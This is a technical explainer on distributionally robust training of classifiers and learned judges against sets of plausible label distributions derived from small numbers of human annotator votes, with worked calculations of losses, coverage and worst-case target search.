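# Training models to be robust over a set of target distributions, and what label-noise tests show

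## Human labels as a distribution, and training against the worst case

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that people have labelled, and people often label the same example differently. In a task called natural language inference, people judge whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), is left open by it (neutral) or conflicts with it (contradiction). Suppose five people read "The committee met for ten minutes and approved the budget" and then judge "The committee barely discussed the budget." Three choose entailment, one chooses neutral and one chooses contradiction.

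A model for this task gives a probability to each label, so a developer has to decide which probabilities it should learn for each item, known as the item's target distribution. One candidate is the empirical distribution, the share of the available annotators who gave each label, which here is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The developer usually wants the population distribution, the shares that would result if every member of the intended population of annotators labelled the item. In distributionally robust training, the developer accounts for the gap between the two by defining a set of plausible target distributions around the empirical distribution and training the model against whichever one it currently handles worst.

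Five votes are weak evidence about a population. If the population splits (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), five people picked at random produce the counts 3, 1 and 1 with probability 0.173. If it splits (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so that most people choose a label other than the leading one, the probability is still 0.115. These counts are only 1.5 times as likely under the first split as under the second.

Real data show how far the estimate can be off. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of a set of items from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original labels matched the majority. The majority label changed on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI items and 32% of the 1,599 MNLI items. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening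 to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. If the population splits 93 to 7 in favor of neutral, five random votes would include three or more for entailment about three times in a thousand. That will sometimes happen by chance in a development set of 10,000 items, but the new workers had also passed a different screening, so part of the change may come from the people and the procedure rather than the small sample.

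### Disagreement and error

The two minority votes on the committee item may be sensible, since ten minutes could be plenty for a short budget, and a committee that approves something has presumably discussed it. Or one of the annotators may have misread the question. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by the reasons behind a label. Human label variation arises when people differ for valid reasons, and an annotation error is a label that someone gave for an invalid reason.

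Votes alone don't show why annotators disagree, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked for explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote one sentence to explain each label they chose, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their explanation. Annotators confirmed 89% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, 749 of the original 878 labels survived, an average of 1.5 per item. Much of the disagreement was therefore genuine, though a noticeable part came from errors.

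Which labels are kept depends on who checks them. In one example from the dataset, the premise is that a newspaper insert can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. In the first round, entailment got one vote, neutral two and contradiction one. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, leaving only neutral. But two of the other three annotators found the explanation for contradiction sensible, so a rule based on peers' judgments would have kept that label.

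In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a finer breakdown from survey research. They write an observed label as a true value plus three errors: one from the item, such as ambiguous wording; one from the annotator, which persists across items; and one from the moment, such as fatigue. They also allow the true value to differ from person to person, which suits tasks like judging hate speech better than a single shared truth.

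Extra votes fix only some of these problems, which matters for robust training. A hundred annotators give a much better estimate of the population distribution than five, but if a tenth of the population misreads the question, about a tenth of the hundred will too. Nie and colleagues therefore guarded against carelessness by mixing in items with a near-unanimous answer and blocking anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. A set of plausible targets around the votes has the same limitation as a larger sample. It covers both genuine disagreement and mistakes, and a developer cannot use it to tell which of them a vote represents.

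### Two ways to train on five votes

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities fit the target badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the model's probability, weighted by the target distribution. For a target p and a prediction q over three labels:

CE(p, q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃)

Suppose the model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the committee item. With natural logarithms, its cross-entropy against the votes is 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 2.303 + 0.2 × 2.303, or 1.055. Because the votes are split, even a perfect prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would have a cross-entropy of 0.950, which is the target's entropy. The difference, 0.105, is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the prediction matches the target. As long as the target stays fixed, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant, so minimizing either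 leads to the same model. If an adversary can change the target, the target's entropy can change too, and the worst target under cross-entropy may not be the worst under KL divergence.

Developers commonly discard the minority votes. They take the majority label and treat the target as (1, 0, 0), so the loss simplifies to −log q₁. For the prediction above, that is 0.223, and it keeps falling as the model approaches certainty in that label. A model that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a majority-label loss of only 0.020, but its cross-entropy against the five votes is 1.854.

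Training on the majority label and training on the full distribution can change a model in opposite directions. A gradient step changes the raw score of each label in proportion to the target minus the prediction. If the model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), that difference is (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1) for the majority label, which raises confidence in entailment, and (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) for the full distribution, which lowers it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that using one randomly drawn vote as the label on each pass through the data gives the same loss on average as using the full distribution, so the loss doesn't need fractional labels.

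*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the full distribution of human labels with training on the majority label, using three datasets. Training on the full distribution reduced KL divergence from the annotators' distribution on all three, from 0.596 to 0.406 on ambiguous images, from 0.367 to 0.319 on inference items with 100 labels each, and from 0.430 to 0.361 on politeness ratings. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference items and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

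Singh and colleagues conclude that where people legitimately disagree, the annotation distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. There is good support for the claim that the disagreement is real and a model should reproduce it, but it does not follow that the collected votes measure it exactly. The politeness dataset has an average of 6.7 annotators per item, and a different group of the same size would have given different fractions. Robust training aims to reproduce the disagreement while allowing for error in the measured fractions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of having fewer votes, using images with many human labels. Their model had a cross-entropy of 0.586 against the full human distribution when trained on five sampled votes per image, and 0.510 when trained on all the votes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the results did not improve steadily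 as votes were added: 50 sampled votes did slightly worse than 25.

### The min-max objective

Call the set of target distributions that a developer treats as plausible the perturbation set. It usually contains every distribution within some fixed distance of the votes, and the choice of that distance is a problem of its own. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then picks the model parameters θ that solve:

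minimize over θ: the average over items x of [ the maximum of CE(p, q_θ(x)) over all p in the perturbation set of x ]

The inner maximization finds the worst-case target for the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to it. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train language models with this kind of objective, combining KL divergence with a smaller term for the majority label.

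A perturbation set with just two targets is enough to show the effect. For the committee item, these are the empirical distribution and the flatter distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). We compare three predictions.

| Prediction | Loss if the target is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Loss if the target is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.055 | 1.471 | 1.471 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.950 | 1.170 | 1.170 |
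| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.031 | 1.089 | 1.089 |

The middle row is best under ordinary training on the full distribution, but the bottom row is best under the min-max objective because its highest loss is lower than any other row's. If the votes are exactly right, the bottom row's loss is 0.081 higher than the middle row's.

In exchange, the developer knows that the loss on this item will not exceed 1.089, whichever target in the set is the true one. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, point out that a bound of this kind follows directly from the assumption that the truth lies in the set, and that nobody can tighten it without further information. If that assumption is wrong, the bound may not hold. For example, if the population actually splits (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which is outside the set, the prediction in the bottom row has a loss of 1.175. The bound also applies only to items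 in the training data, not to items the model has never seen.

### From Wald to machine learning

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the underlying rule to decision theory in the mid-twentieth century. The rule is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. One can read it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and nature, having seen the move, makes the most harmful reply.

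Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace how this became an optimization method. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programs, which minimize expected loss under a known probability distribution. But the distribution is seldom known, and the solutions can be sensitive to errors in it. Soyster's robust optimization of 1973 dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst value in a set, which is safe but often too cautious. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) keeps the probabilities and guards against the worst distribution in a set. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a merchant who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. But many distributions share a mean and variance, and some of them are quite implausible. From 2013 on, researchers turned to sets that contain every distribution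 near a reference, typically the empirical distribution of past data. The sets around annotators' votes are of this newer type.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the older methods are the two extremes of DRO. A set with only the true distribution gives stochastic optimization, and a set with every possible distribution gives robust optimization. On the committee item, a set with only (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives ordinary training on the votes. A set with every distribution over the three labels lets the adversary put all the probability on whichever label the model rates lowest. The model's best response is then to give each label one third, so the five votes have no influence. Useful training uses a set between these two extremes.

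### Changing labels and changing inputs

Classical adversarial training is better known and has the same min-max form. Its adversary alters the input, for instance by adding a faint pattern to a photograph, but keeps the label, and the model learns to give the same answer anyway. In the training described here, the adversary moves probability between the labels and leaves the two committee sentences unchanged.

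*Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) describes earlier classifiers trained against changes to both inputs and labels, with a separate set of allowed changes for each. One set let every input shift by up to a fixed distance. The other let an adversary flip the labels of up to a fixed number of training points. Flipping labels is cruder than moving probability between them, because each label is either right or wrong. The limit on flips also applies to the dataset as a whole, so the adversary can concentrate them on the items where they do the most damage. Chen and colleagues' method prevents this by setting a limit for each item.

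Chen and colleagues reasonably call their method adversarial training and its result robustness, but these terms can be misread because they are also used for changes to the input. A model that handles every plausible split of votes on the committee item has not been trained on a reworded version of it.

### Learned judges

Much of the recent interest in target distributions comes from learned judges, which are models that developers train to judge as people would. A language-model judge might read a summary and rate it from 1 to 5. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies so that the chatbot can learn to write higher-scoring ones. Both replace human evaluators who are too slow or expensive to consult every time, and any mistake they learn affects everything they grade.

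Human labels of quality are unusually uncertain, partly because quality is a matter of opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, which six people had rated from 0 to 4. All six agreed on 8.5% of the messages when rating how well a message captured the change, and on 21% when rating how well it explained the reason. On nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. Studies of judges commonly treat the median of such ratings as the truth, a habit that He and colleagues call the "ground-truth illusion".

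Annotators also disagree about which of two replies is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets by cause and found that most came from underspecified requests or differences in taste over style. Standard reward models assume such disagreement is simple noise. The form of the question also matters. In pilot studies for a benchmark of long conversations, described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that annotators struggled to rank reasonable replies against each other, so the researchers instead asked them whether each reply was reasonable.

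Chen and colleagues note that most existing datasets have a single label per item, and one of the four they use guarantees only one human preference per comparison. A single vote gives an empirical distribution of (1, 0, 0), which looks like perfect agreement but gives almost no information. For such an item, nearly everything the model learns about disagreement has to come from other items or from the set of target distributions that the developer defines around that one vote.

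## How the set of plausible targets is chosen

A developer defines a perturbation set by choosing a centre, a distance measure and a radius. Chen and colleagues centre their set on the empirical distribution, use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and try six radii from 0 to 0.25. They keep only points that are valid distributions, with no negative probabilities and a total of one. These choices determine whether the set contains the population distribution and how much influence the votes keep.

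### The centre

The empirical distribution is the obvious centre, so it helps to know how far it usually lies from the population distribution. Suppose a developer picks n annotators independently and at random from a population in which a share pᵢ would choose label i. The number of annotators who choose that label has variance npᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so their share has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Adding this up over the labels gives the expected squared Euclidean distance between the votes and the population:

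(1 − Σpᵢ²) / n

If a population splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the squares sum to 0.46, so the expected squared error with n annotators is 0.54/n. Its square root, a reasonable measure of the typical error, is 0.73 with one annotator, 0.33 with five and 0.07 with 100. Halving the typical error takes four times as many annotators.

The formula depends on the population probabilities, which the developer doesn't know. The developer can estimate them from the votes, but the estimated error is then zero when all the annotators agree on an item, which is far too optimistic for small groups. A safer option is to use the formula's largest value, which occurs when every label is equally popular. For three labels and five annotators, that value is 0.37, not much more than 0.33. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives an error bound computed entirely from the sample, although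 it uses a different distance.

A developer can also move the centre with add-one smoothing, which adds one vote to each label's count. If five annotators split 3, 2 and 0, the smoothed counts are 4, 3 and 1, and the centre moves from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). Giving some probability to the label that nobody chose is sensible, because a label that 10% of the population would choose gets no votes from five people 59% of the time.

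For the population (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), smoothing reduces the typical error with five annotators from 0.33 to 0.24. But it pulls every item toward an even split, including those on which people agree. For a population of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it raises the typical error from 0.09 to 0.30. A developer who expects most items to be nearly unanimous should add much less than one vote per label. The amount of smoothing matters less as votes accumulate, because the smoothed and unsmoothed centres converge.

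### The distance

Suppose five people rate a summary from 1 to 5. Two give it a 3 and three give it a 4. The table compares three populations that the developer might want to include in the set. Each matches the votes except that a tenth of the probability is moved from a rating of 4 to another rating.

| Distance from the votes | Moved from 4 to 3 | Moved from 4 to 5 | Moved from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
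| Euclidean | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| KL divergence | 0.020 | infinite | infinite |
| Pearson chi-square | 0.042 | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Wasserstein | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Like Euclidean distance, it treats the three populations alike.

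KL divergence and Pearson's chi-square compare the population's probability for each label with the label's share of the votes. Chi-square squares each difference and divides it by the vote share. Both distances are infinite when the population gives any probability to a label without votes, so no finite radius can bring such a population into the set. This is a serious problem with few annotators. When five people vote on an item whose population splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), at least one label gets no votes in 69% of draws. A KL set centred on the raw votes can therefore contain the population in at most 31% of draws.

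Smoothing solves this problem because it leaves no label at zero. *Quantum chi-squared tomography and mutual information testing* (2023) includes a bound for add-one smoothing. If there are at least as many votes as labels, the expected chi-square error is at most twice the number of labels divided by the number of votes. For three labels and five votes, the bound is 1.2, which is loose but finite.

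Another solution is to reverse the KL divergence, averaging over the votes instead of over the population. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set of populations a likelihood set, because it contains every population that makes the observed votes sufficiently probable. For example, the five committee votes were 1.5 times as likely under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as under (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the reverse KL divergence between these distributions is (ln 1.5)/5, or about 0.081. A likelihood set can include populations that favor an unseen label, but it excludes any population that gives zero probability to a label someone chose. Reversing the chi-square distance, which gives the Neyman version, has the same effect.

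The set of plausible targets depends on which outcomes it may include as well as on the choice of distance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the DRO literature often uses restricted sets, which exclude outcomes absent from the data even when the distance would allow them. That restriction makes little sense when there are only a handful of votes, since an unseen label may just be uncommon.

Only Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the ratings. It multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The developer chooses the distance between each pair of labels. If that distance is the number of points between two ratings, moving a tenth of the probability from 4 to 1 gives a total of 0.3, while moving it from 4 to 5 gives 0.1. A set with radius 0.1 would therefore allow the second change but not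 the first. This suits ratings because someone who might have given a 4 is more likely to give a 5 than a 1. For labels without a natural order, the developer can set the distance between every pair to 1, which makes Wasserstein distance equal to total variation.

The distances also differ in how easily a computer can find the worst-case target. With cross-entropy, the loss is a weighted sum of the target's probabilities. For total variation, the adversary moves probability from the labels with the lowest loss to the label with the highest, which takes little more than a sort. KL and chi-square sets require a search for one number that controls how strongly to reweight the labels. Wasserstein sets require a small linear program, and Chen and colleagues use a convex solver to keep their targets inside the Euclidean ball. With three or five labels, none of this takes much computation compared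 with training a language model, so saving computation is a weak reason to choose a distance that excludes plausible populations.

### The radius

A radius is usually justified by its coverage, the probability that the set contains the population distribution. A theorem in Kuhn and colleagues' survey states that if a set built from random samples contains the true distribution with probability 95%, then the worst-case loss over the set is at least the true expected loss with probability at least 95%. The bound holds for all models at once, so it still applies to a model trained on the same votes. But a developer who builds a separate 95% set for each of 10,000 items should expect about 500 of the sets to miss the true distribution for their item.

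Listing all 21 possible vote counts gives the coverage for five votes. The figures here are calculated directly for the population (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), not taken from a published experiment. Only four of the counts give vote shares within 0.25 of the population.

| Votes for each label | Euclidean distance from the population | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.141 | 0.130 |
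| 4, 1, 0 | 0.245 | 0.194 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.245 | 0.097 |

The probabilities sum to 0.616, so a ball of radius 0.25 around the votes contains the population in about 62% of draws. Reducing the radius to 0.24 excludes two of the counts and cuts coverage to 32%. With 100 annotators, a ball of radius 0.25 almost always contains the population.

With one annotator and no smoothing, the set never contains the population. Even the nearest possible vote, (1, 0, 0) for the leading label, is 0.51 away from it. More generally, a ball of radius 0.25 around a single vote contains only populations in which at least 80% of people agree with that annotator. Smoothing moves the centre to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) when the annotator picks the leading label, so the set contains the population in those 60% of draws.

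To reach 95% coverage with five votes and no smoothing, the radius in this example has to be 0.51, which is too large to be useful. The committee item's votes, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), are only 0.33 from an even split among the three labels, so a set with radius 0.51 includes the even split. The best worst-case prediction is then one third for each label, because any other prediction has a higher loss against the even split. This is the same prediction that is best when the set contains every distribution.

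A ball may be an inefficient shape, and a better one might avoid this problem. Statisticians have studied the same question when constructing confidence regions. Chafaï and Concordet (2008), in *Confidence regions for the multinomial parameter with small sample size*, explain that regions based on large-sample approximations have unreliable coverage when there are few observations, while regions based on general concentration inequalities are too large to be useful.

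The standard approximation for a likelihood set can miss its nominal coverage when there are few votes. For three labels and a nominal coverage of 95%, it sets the radius to 5.99 divided by twice the number of votes, which is 0.60 for five votes. Calculating over every possible split of the five votes gives an actual coverage of 98% for the population (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but only 91% for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33).

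Chafaï and Concordet instead test each possible population separately. They rank the possible vote counts by their probability under that population and accept the most probable ones until their total probability is at least 95%. The population belongs to the region if the observed votes are among the accepted counts. For the population (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 11 of the 21 possible counts are enough to reach 95%. Malloy, Tripathy and Nowak (2020) proved in *Optimal Confidence Regions for the Multinomial Parameter* that a version of this method gives the smallest regions on average of any method with guaranteed coverage. The region is easy to calculate for small samples, but its irregular shape makes it harder to search for the worst target.

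Even this region contains the even split for the committee item. Five votes from an evenly divided population would often fall 3, 1 and 1, so those votes can't rule out an even split at the 95% level, although five unanimous votes can. Changing the region's shape won't fix this lack of evidence.

A developer can accept lower coverage, or judge the radius by how well the trained model performs. Chen and colleagues judge it by performance. They give no argument that their sets contain the population distribution, and they use the same radius for every item in an experiment, regardless of how many people labelled it. Their largest radius, 0.25, is smaller than the typical error with five annotators and more than three times the typical error with 100. A radius that shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators would fit the sampling error better. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if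 the radius shrinks more slowly, it eventually affects the solution more than the sampling error does, and if it shrinks faster, it eventually has almost no effect.

Tuning the radius for performance is a reasonable way to regularize a model by discouraging it from fitting accidents in the data. But the best-performing radius may be much too small for the set to contain the target distribution. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset, using a Wasserstein set around the whole labelled sample. The radius with the best test performance was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution. As they increased the radius, the classifier's confidence fell to 50% for both classes long before the set was large enough to contain the test distribution. A model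 trained for one radius could also perform badly on distributions only slightly outside it.

### Shrinking the set with unlabelled data

Frogner and colleagues removed implausible distributions from the set. The set contains joint distributions of inputs and labels, so without this restriction an adversary could move probability to inputs that rarely or never occur. Unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect and show which inputs do occur, so the method keeps only distributions whose inputs match the unlabelled data. It also requires the overall share of each label to lie within a given interval, which can come from prior knowledge or from the labelled examples.

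The main comparison used logistic regression models on several two-class datasets and gave each method the smallest radius that would include the true distribution. On all but one dataset, the conventional method gave each class equal probability and guaranteed no better performance than random guessing, even with 1,000 labelled examples. The new method produced useful classifiers and better guarantees on every dataset, at sample sizes where the conventional method failed. This held even when the label intervals were 95% confidence intervals estimated from the labelled examples, although knowing the exact label shares gave stronger guarantees with fewer examples.

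The extra constraints also change how a developer can choose the radius. If the radius is too small, no distribution satisfies all the constraints and the optimization becomes unbounded, so the developer can detect the problem. Above that minimum, performance in Frogner and colleagues' experiments stayed roughly flat as the radius grew, until the model's confidence dropped sharply. They therefore suggest using the largest radius that keeps confidence above a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 for median confidence on the unlabelled examples often gave a radius large enough to include the true distribution.

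This is good evidence that a better-shaped set can be both large enough and informative. However, the main comparison used the test data to calculate the radius, which a developer can't do in practice. Each training step also takes more computation as the number of labelled examples grows.

The method also doesn't transfer directly to the votes on one item. The committee sentences are fixed, so there are no implausible inputs to remove, and unlabelled sentence pairs don't show how people's votes on this pair would split. The closest equivalent is outside information about labels. If a developer knew that at least half the population would choose entailment on the committee item, they could exclude the even split from the set. Limits on the average label shares across many items could also help, but they would tie the items' targets together, so the adversary could no longer choose each one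 separately.

### Annotators from the wrong population

These coverage calculations assume that the annotators are an independent random sample from the intended population. Suppose that population splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the developer recruits from a pool that splits (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), a distance of 0.42 away. With five annotators from this pool, a ball of radius 0.25 around the votes contains the intended distribution in 25% of draws, compared with 62% when the annotators come from the intended population. With 100 annotators from the same pool, it does so in less than 1% of draws.

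More votes make coverage worse here because the empirical distribution converges to the pool's distribution of opinion. A radius based on the sampling formula makes coverage even worse, since it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07 as votes are added while the gap stays at 0.42. The gap can't be detected from the votes, because a hundred votes from this pool look the same as a hundred votes from an intended population that splits (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

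A larger radius can allow for such a gap, but the developer needs other information to decide how much larger. Kuhn and colleagues describe a simple case. If at most a tenth of the data comes from an unknown source and the rest from the right population, the mixture is at most 0.1 from the right distribution in total variation. A developer who trusts that limit on the unknown data, perhaps because of a screening test, can add 0.1 to the allowance for sampling error. If the whole pool might be wrong, the same reasoning gives a radius of 1, and the set contains every possible distribution. Comparing the votes of separately recruited annotator panels can give a more useful estimate of the gap.

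## How the worst target in the set is found

The worst-case target for an item depends on the model's current prediction, so the training program has to search for it again after each update. Kuhn and colleagues call this search "nature's subproblem". Its difficulty depends mostly on the loss. For cross-entropy in a Euclidean ball, a short formula gives the worst target exactly. Chen and colleagues use KL divergence, which has no such formula, and their search can stop well short of the worst target.

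### An exact formula for cross-entropy

Let ℓᵢ = −log qᵢ be the model's loss on label i. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so moving a tenth of the probability from one label to another changes the cross-entropy by the same amount whatever the rest of the target looks like.

Suppose the perturbation set is a ball of radius r around a centre c. The adversary adds a change d to the centre, and the entries of d must sum to zero so that the probabilities still sum to one. The loss rises by the sum of dᵢℓᵢ over the labels. Subtracting the average loss ℓ̄ from every ℓᵢ leaves this sum unchanged, because the entries of d cancel out. The rise is therefore the dot product of d with the centred losses, ℓᵢ − ℓ̄. For a change of fixed length, the dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the worst-case target is:

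pᵢ = cᵢ + r (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / √(Σⱼ (ℓⱼ − ℓ̄)²)

The table applies this formula to the committee item, for a model that predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a radius of 0.25.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Model's probability | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Loss on the label | 0.357 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| Loss minus the average | −1.066 | 0.187 | 0.880 |
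| Change to the target | −0.191 | +0.033 | +0.158 |
| Worst-case target | 0.409 | 0.233 | 0.358 |

The cross-entropy rises from 1.00 to 1.35. The increase is the radius times the length of the centred vector, 0.25 × 1.39, so it depends on the model's probabilities and not on the votes. The adversary can raise the cross-entropy unless the model gives every label the same probability.

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) use the same result in reinforcement learning. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies an agent that doesn't know exactly how likely each next state is. The worst probabilities are the full radius away from the original estimate, shifted away from valuable states, so the formula above applies with its sign reversed.

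The formula works only if no probability falls below zero. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes the radius is small enough to prevent this. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they usually ignore the constraint in practice, which can allow absurd models and make the agent needlessly cautious. The constraint is harder to ignore when the probabilities come from a few annotators' votes, because many labels start with a probability close to zero.

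Suppose nine of ten annotators choose the first of three labels and one chooses the second, while the model predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). With a radius of 0.25, the formula gives the second label a probability of −0.06. Adam and Mácha (2019), in *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities*, prove what the exact answer looks like in such cases:

pᵢ = max(cᵢ + (ℓᵢ − λ)/μ, 0)

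The number λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and μ puts the target at distance r from the centre. A computer can find both by solving one equation in one unknown. In this example the exact worst-case target is (0.80, 0, 0.20), with a loss of 1.43. Ignoring the constraint would slightly overstate the loss as 1.45.

In that example, the third label had no votes, but the adversary still gave it a fifth of the probability. To rule out unseen labels, a developer can adapt a result from *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) that excludes states an agent can never reach. The adversary then computes the average loss and the length of the vector using only the permitted labels.

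Image-classification researchers had already trained models against the worst label under cross-entropy. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) start from a single correct label and let the adversary move a share α of the probability. The worst choice moves all of α to the label that the model rates least likely. They report no significant increase in training time, since the method only changes the labels in an ordinary loss. *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples* (2021) arrives at the same kind of target.

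*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) instead spreads the probability over all the wrong labels, giving more to those with a higher loss. When the wrong labels have equal losses, this rule reduces to ordinary label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label evenly to the others.

### Gradient ascent on KL divergence

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, look for the worst-case target by projected gradient ascent. For each item in a batch, the program works as follows:

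1. Start with the target equal to the empirical distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the target, which is log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 for label i.
3. Add 0.05 times the gradient to the target.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid distribution within the radius of the votes. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the target has taken five steps.
6. Hold the target fixed and update the model to reduce its loss.

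The "+ 1" in the gradient has no effect, because the projection removes any equal change to all the labels. The majority-label term in Chen and colleagues' loss doesn't involve the target, so it doesn't affect the search either. KL divergence and cross-entropy train the same model once the target is fixed, so the choice between them matters only in steps 1 to 5.

In those steps, an adversary can increase the KL divergence by choosing a target that the model predicts badly or simply a more certain target, which has less entropy to subtract. A good reason to use KL divergence is that it counts only the loss that a better model could avoid, but it makes the search harder.

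The next table works through the five steps for the committee item, again with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a radius of 0.25. The figures come from applying Chen and colleagues' published settings by hand to this example, which they do not report.

| Steps taken | Target | Distance from the votes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | 0 | 0.046 |
| 1 | (0.583, 0.191, 0.226) | 0.032 | 0.069 |
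| 2 | (0.564, 0.179, 0.257) | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 3 | (0.543, 0.163, 0.293) | 0.115 | 0.145 |
| 4 | (0.520, 0.143, 0.337) | 0.168 | 0.207 |
| 5 | (0.496, 0.116, 0.388) | 0.231 | 0.292 |

The steps get longer because the gradient grows as the target moves away from the prediction, but they run out before the target reaches the edge of the ball. On this item, a radius of 0.25 therefore has the same effect as a radius of 1. A radius of 0.1 would stop the adversary on the third step.

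The largest KL divergence in the ball is 0.371, at (0.66, 0, 0.34). The search is moving toward this target but would need roughly 40 steps of this size to reach it. The target is quite different from the worst one for cross-entropy, (0.41, 0.23, 0.36). It gives neutral no probability and gives entailment more than the annotators did. Its cross-entropy is 1.01, barely above the 1.00 for the annotators' votes. Nearly all of the increase in KL divergence comes from the drop in entropy, from 0.95 for the votes to 0.64 for this target.

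### Where the search fails

The remaining problems also follow from the mathematics of the search, and the examples below are calculations, not reported experiments.

KL divergence is convex in the target, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. Gradient descent can therefore find the single lowest point, but gradient ascent may stop at a low peak because there can be several peaks at the edges of the allowed range. Suppose eight of ten people prefer reply A to reply B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.81. With a radius of 0.25, the target for A can range from 0.62 to 0.98. The KL divergence is 0.134 at the upper end and 0.095 at the lower end. But the search starts at 0.80, just below the model's 0.81, where KL divergence increases as the target probability falls. It can therefore only reach the lower end, however many steps it takes. The committee item also has two peaks,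 at 0.371 and 0.139, but there the search happens to move toward the higher one.

Labels without votes cause a more serious problem. As pᵢ approaches zero, log(pᵢ/qᵢ) goes to minus infinity, so ascent always pushes an unseen label down and the projection returns it to zero. If an item has a single vote, or if all its annotators agree, the search ends where it began. This does the most harm when the model is overconfident. For a model that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on an item with one vote, the search returns (1, 0, 0), where the KL divergence is 0.020, although the ball also contains (0.82, 0.18, 0), where the divergence is 0.364. Training on these items then doesn't protect the model if other people would disagree with the label.

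Software can't add minus infinity to a probability, so programmers commonly add a tiny constant inside the logarithm. If the constant is much smaller than the model's probability for the label, the gradient is still strongly negative and the label stays at zero. It is uncertain how Chen and colleagues handled unseen labels. Their paper describes no smoothing, and Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) noted that no code was available when they re-implemented the method as a comparison for *Human-Residual Steering*.

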